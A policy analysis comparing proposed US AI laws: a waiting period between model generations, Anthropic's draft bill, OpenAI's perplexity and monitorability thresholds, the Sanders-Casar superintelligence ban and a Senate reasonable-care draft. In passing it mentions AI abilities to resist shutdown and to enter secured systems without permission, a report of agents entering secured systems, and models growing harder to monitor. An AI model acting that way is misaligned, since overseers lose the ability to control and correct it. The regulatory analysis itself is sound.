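Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, each generation might finish the next one sooner. The wait sets a minimum time between generations. If the wait lasts *W* days and a new model then spends *D* days helping to build its successor, a company can complete at most 365 ÷ (*W* + *D*) generations a year. The values of *D* in this table are invented.

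| Wait | Generations a year if *D* is 180 days | If *D* is 30 days | If *D* is 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The rule would place little burden on companies while development is slow and restrain them heavily if development became very fast, which suits its purpose. The 14-day row shows the wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. That wait applies to new models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work.

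Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, said that Amodei's proposals would not stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reported. The table partly supports his claim. If *D* fell from 180 days to 30, a company that kept to a 90-day wait would still complete three generations a year instead of two. The wait also does not limit how much each generation improves.

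In the passage translated in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the waiting requirement would apply to a model with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If it made ten models in a row, each 5 per cent better than the last on some index, the total improvement would be 63 per cent, yet none of them might count as a significant advance. A statute could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that was subject to the wait.

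An agency could also extend the wait greatly at its own discretion, so an official who disliked a company could keep delaying its best model unless Congress added the kind of limits on blocking powers described earlier. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected that Amodei says a great deal about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the regulators who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. The published accounts of the essay contain no answer to this objection.

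### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft

Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor", with states free to go further "in most areas", as thezvi quotes him. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. Both positions would leave existing checks in place, except in any areas where states could not go further.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill that would have done less among a few congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes its main provisions. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage.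 The danger had to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The draft would have overridden SB 53 and some other state laws.

The casualty and damage figures match those in SB 53, but California uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and report. The proposal uses them as a condition for blocking a model and also requires the danger to be imminent, which makes the test much harder to meet. Officials probably could not have blocked the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

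Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make it harder to suspend dangerous models than under current law. The government already has some means of doing so. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic told its critics it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

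The change between October and November could be a response to criticism, or the essay could describe a law that Anthropic does not expect to have to obey. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI believes the second explanation. In October he had called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order. By 30 November he predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws whatever its chief executive wrote. He proposed a fair test, which is to write the bill that the essay describes and see whether the company supports it. Part of that bill may already exist, since Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

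### How intelligent is too intelligent?

OpenAI and the sponsors of the ban both want to stop AI from becoming too capable for people to control, so both have to specify how capable is too capable.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a score for how well a language model predicts text. For each word or fragment in a passage, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next:

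perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability improves to one in six, the perplexity falls to 6. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall as models become more capable, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

A model can become more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same, for example when someone connects it to hacking tools. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same passages and divides them in the same way, and a developer can spoil the comparison by training on the test. A company facing a legal limit might also find a way to make its model worse at predicting text without making it worse at solving problems. A person's skill at guessing the next word is a poor guide to their ability to plan an attack,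 and there is no obvious way to convert the score into a distance from human intelligence, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

OpenAI's condition for passing the first threshold may be more useful. It would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing and why. Monitorability bears directly on loss of control, and OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

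The wording of the ban has already changed. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release introducing the bill three weeks later described AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains". Orlando Advocate reprinted the release as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

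The first wording could arguably have outlawed chatbots already on sale. The effect of the second depends on which humans the model is compared with. A model that beats the average adult in 80 out of 100 domains and the best expert in 20 would be illegal if the standard is the average adult, but legal if it is the best expert.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a third account, in which the bill's criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. If any one of these abilities is enough, the ban covers models that exist now, because OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July. It may cover none if a model needs all of them. The sponsors' release instead treats hacking and resisting shutdown as abilities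 that the department would see removed from a model.

This uncertainty matters more because the penalties are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", which would permanently dissolve them, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). California's $1 million fine is too small to deter a large company, but dissolution may be too severe to use. A court might hesitate to dissolve a company with thousands of employees over a model that scored slightly above a disputed line. The developer might also not know that a model was illegal until after training it.

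### What counts as reasonable care?

The Senate draft sets no such line and instead requires reasonable precautions, a duty that can become stricter as knowledge improves. Courts have long applied similar standards to other products. The weakness is that somebody has to decide before a disaster what is reasonable. Reuters could not find out how the negotiators would define "reasonable". The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who would ask for the proof, at any time, and a secretary who thought AI risk was exaggerated could accept a two-page letter as sufficient.

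The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as AI helping people design nuclear or biological weapons. Negligence suits rest mainly on state law, so the clause could, depending on its wording, cancel a victim's right to sue as well as California's reporting rules and Illinois's audits.

Republicans may not vote for a bill without preemption. The policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote in October that there would be no effective national framework unless Senator Maria Cantwell took preemption seriously. Cantwell is likely to chair the Commerce Committee in January, and the framework she published in October does not discuss preemption. Her plan would have a federal standards agency set the safeguards and require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That would give "reasonable"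 a more definite meaning. The Senate was still far from a deal in October, and the election has since changed who has to agree to one.

### Would they entrench the leading companies?

Le Pogam expects companies with "armies of lawyers" to write the rules aimed at them and keep new competitors out. AI Central argues that open-weight developers would suffer most, because they have no central organisation in which to embed an evaluator.

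The second claim is true of volunteers who adapt a published model, but of almost no one who trains a frontier model from scratch. That takes well over $100 million of computing, so the developer will have an office where an evaluator can work. But reports of Amodei's essay mention no revenue or computing threshold, and the answer to both critics depends on whether there is one. His rules would spare small companies if they had a threshold like California's, but without one the cost of audits and evaluators could have the effect Le Pogam fears.

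The waiting period would probably weaken the leaders' position, because it binds a company whose new model is well ahead, while a rival that is only catching up may not have to wait. OpenAI's limits could have a similar effect, since the leader would reach each one first and have to stop there while others caught up. However, OpenAI's monitorability condition could exclude open-weight models if it requires developers to monitor how their models are used, which an open developer cannot do once other people have copies. If it only requires that people can follow a model's reasoning, an open developer could meet it.

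The ban could protect incumbents too, even though its sponsors call them oligarchs. In their summary, the sponsors do not say that existing models would have to come off the market during the pause. If those models stayed on sale, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep earning money from them while newcomers were barred from building better ones. This protection looks like a side effect, and the companies would also lose the right to improve their own products. Several of their employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, but Amodei opposes any pause.

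### Would they be strong enough?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do. They say Amodei's plan could leave companies building dangerous AI "with a stamp of approval". If a test missed a model's worst abilities, every later step would be useless, including the power to block the model.

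The ban has the same problem, because the new department would also have to determine whether a model was superintelligent. The pause avoids this problem at first, because developers may not build the models that would need testing. But the pause ends once the department has a process for reviewing models, and public safety would then depend on the same imperfect tests. Anyone persuaded by Westover and Sheffield has a reason to want the pause to last until the tests improve, but the sponsors' summary does not require that.

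Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers create a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and foreign developers 2 per cent, and that the ban cuts the American risk to 1 per cent. If the foreign risk stays the same, the total falls from about 6 per cent to 3. If foreign developers take the lead and become careless, raising their risk to 6 per cent, the total rises to about 7. The ban reduces the total as long as the foreign risk stays below about 5 per cent. Sanders and Casar would try to keep it down with treaties and export controls, and Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips. He has not said whether he would accept a pause that China joined, and thezvi wants him to answer that.

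### One change to each proposal

The end of the waiting period in Amodei's outline should depend on what the testers find. As he describes it, the wait ends after 60 or 90 days unless an agency acts, so a company could start using a model to build its successor while evaluators were still arguing about the first model. Congress could instead make the wait last until a tester the company did not choose reports that the model meets published conditions. This would partly answer Yoon's objection, because a dangerous model would be held back for as long as it remained dangerous. It would also partly answer Le Pogam's, because officials could not hold back a model that had passed.

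OpenAI's proposal for limits does not name a body outside the industry that would decide whether safeguards are adequate and could stop a developer that lacks them. Until it does, it amounts to a voluntary standard among competitors, which would do little about a company that ignored it and might break antitrust law. Adding such a body would bring the proposal close to Amodei's fifth principle.

The Senate draft could make people less safe than they are under existing state laws. A clause preserving stricter state rules and the right to sue would remove most of that danger, because even a vague federal duty would then add to existing protections. Such a clause matters more than a definition of "reasonable", because courts and agencies can define the word later but cannot restore a state law that Congress has overridden.

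Sanders and Casar's bill would intervene earliest in the chain of events leading to catastrophe, but what it forbids is unclear. Its sponsors could define the limit with a published list of tests instead of a general comparison with humans, and require developers to stop for review at a level safely below that limit. If the limit were 100 on some agreed scale, training might have to stop for review at 80. Developers would get a warning before they committed a crime, and prosecutors would have something definite to prove. Anyone could also check which models now on sale the bill would make illegal.
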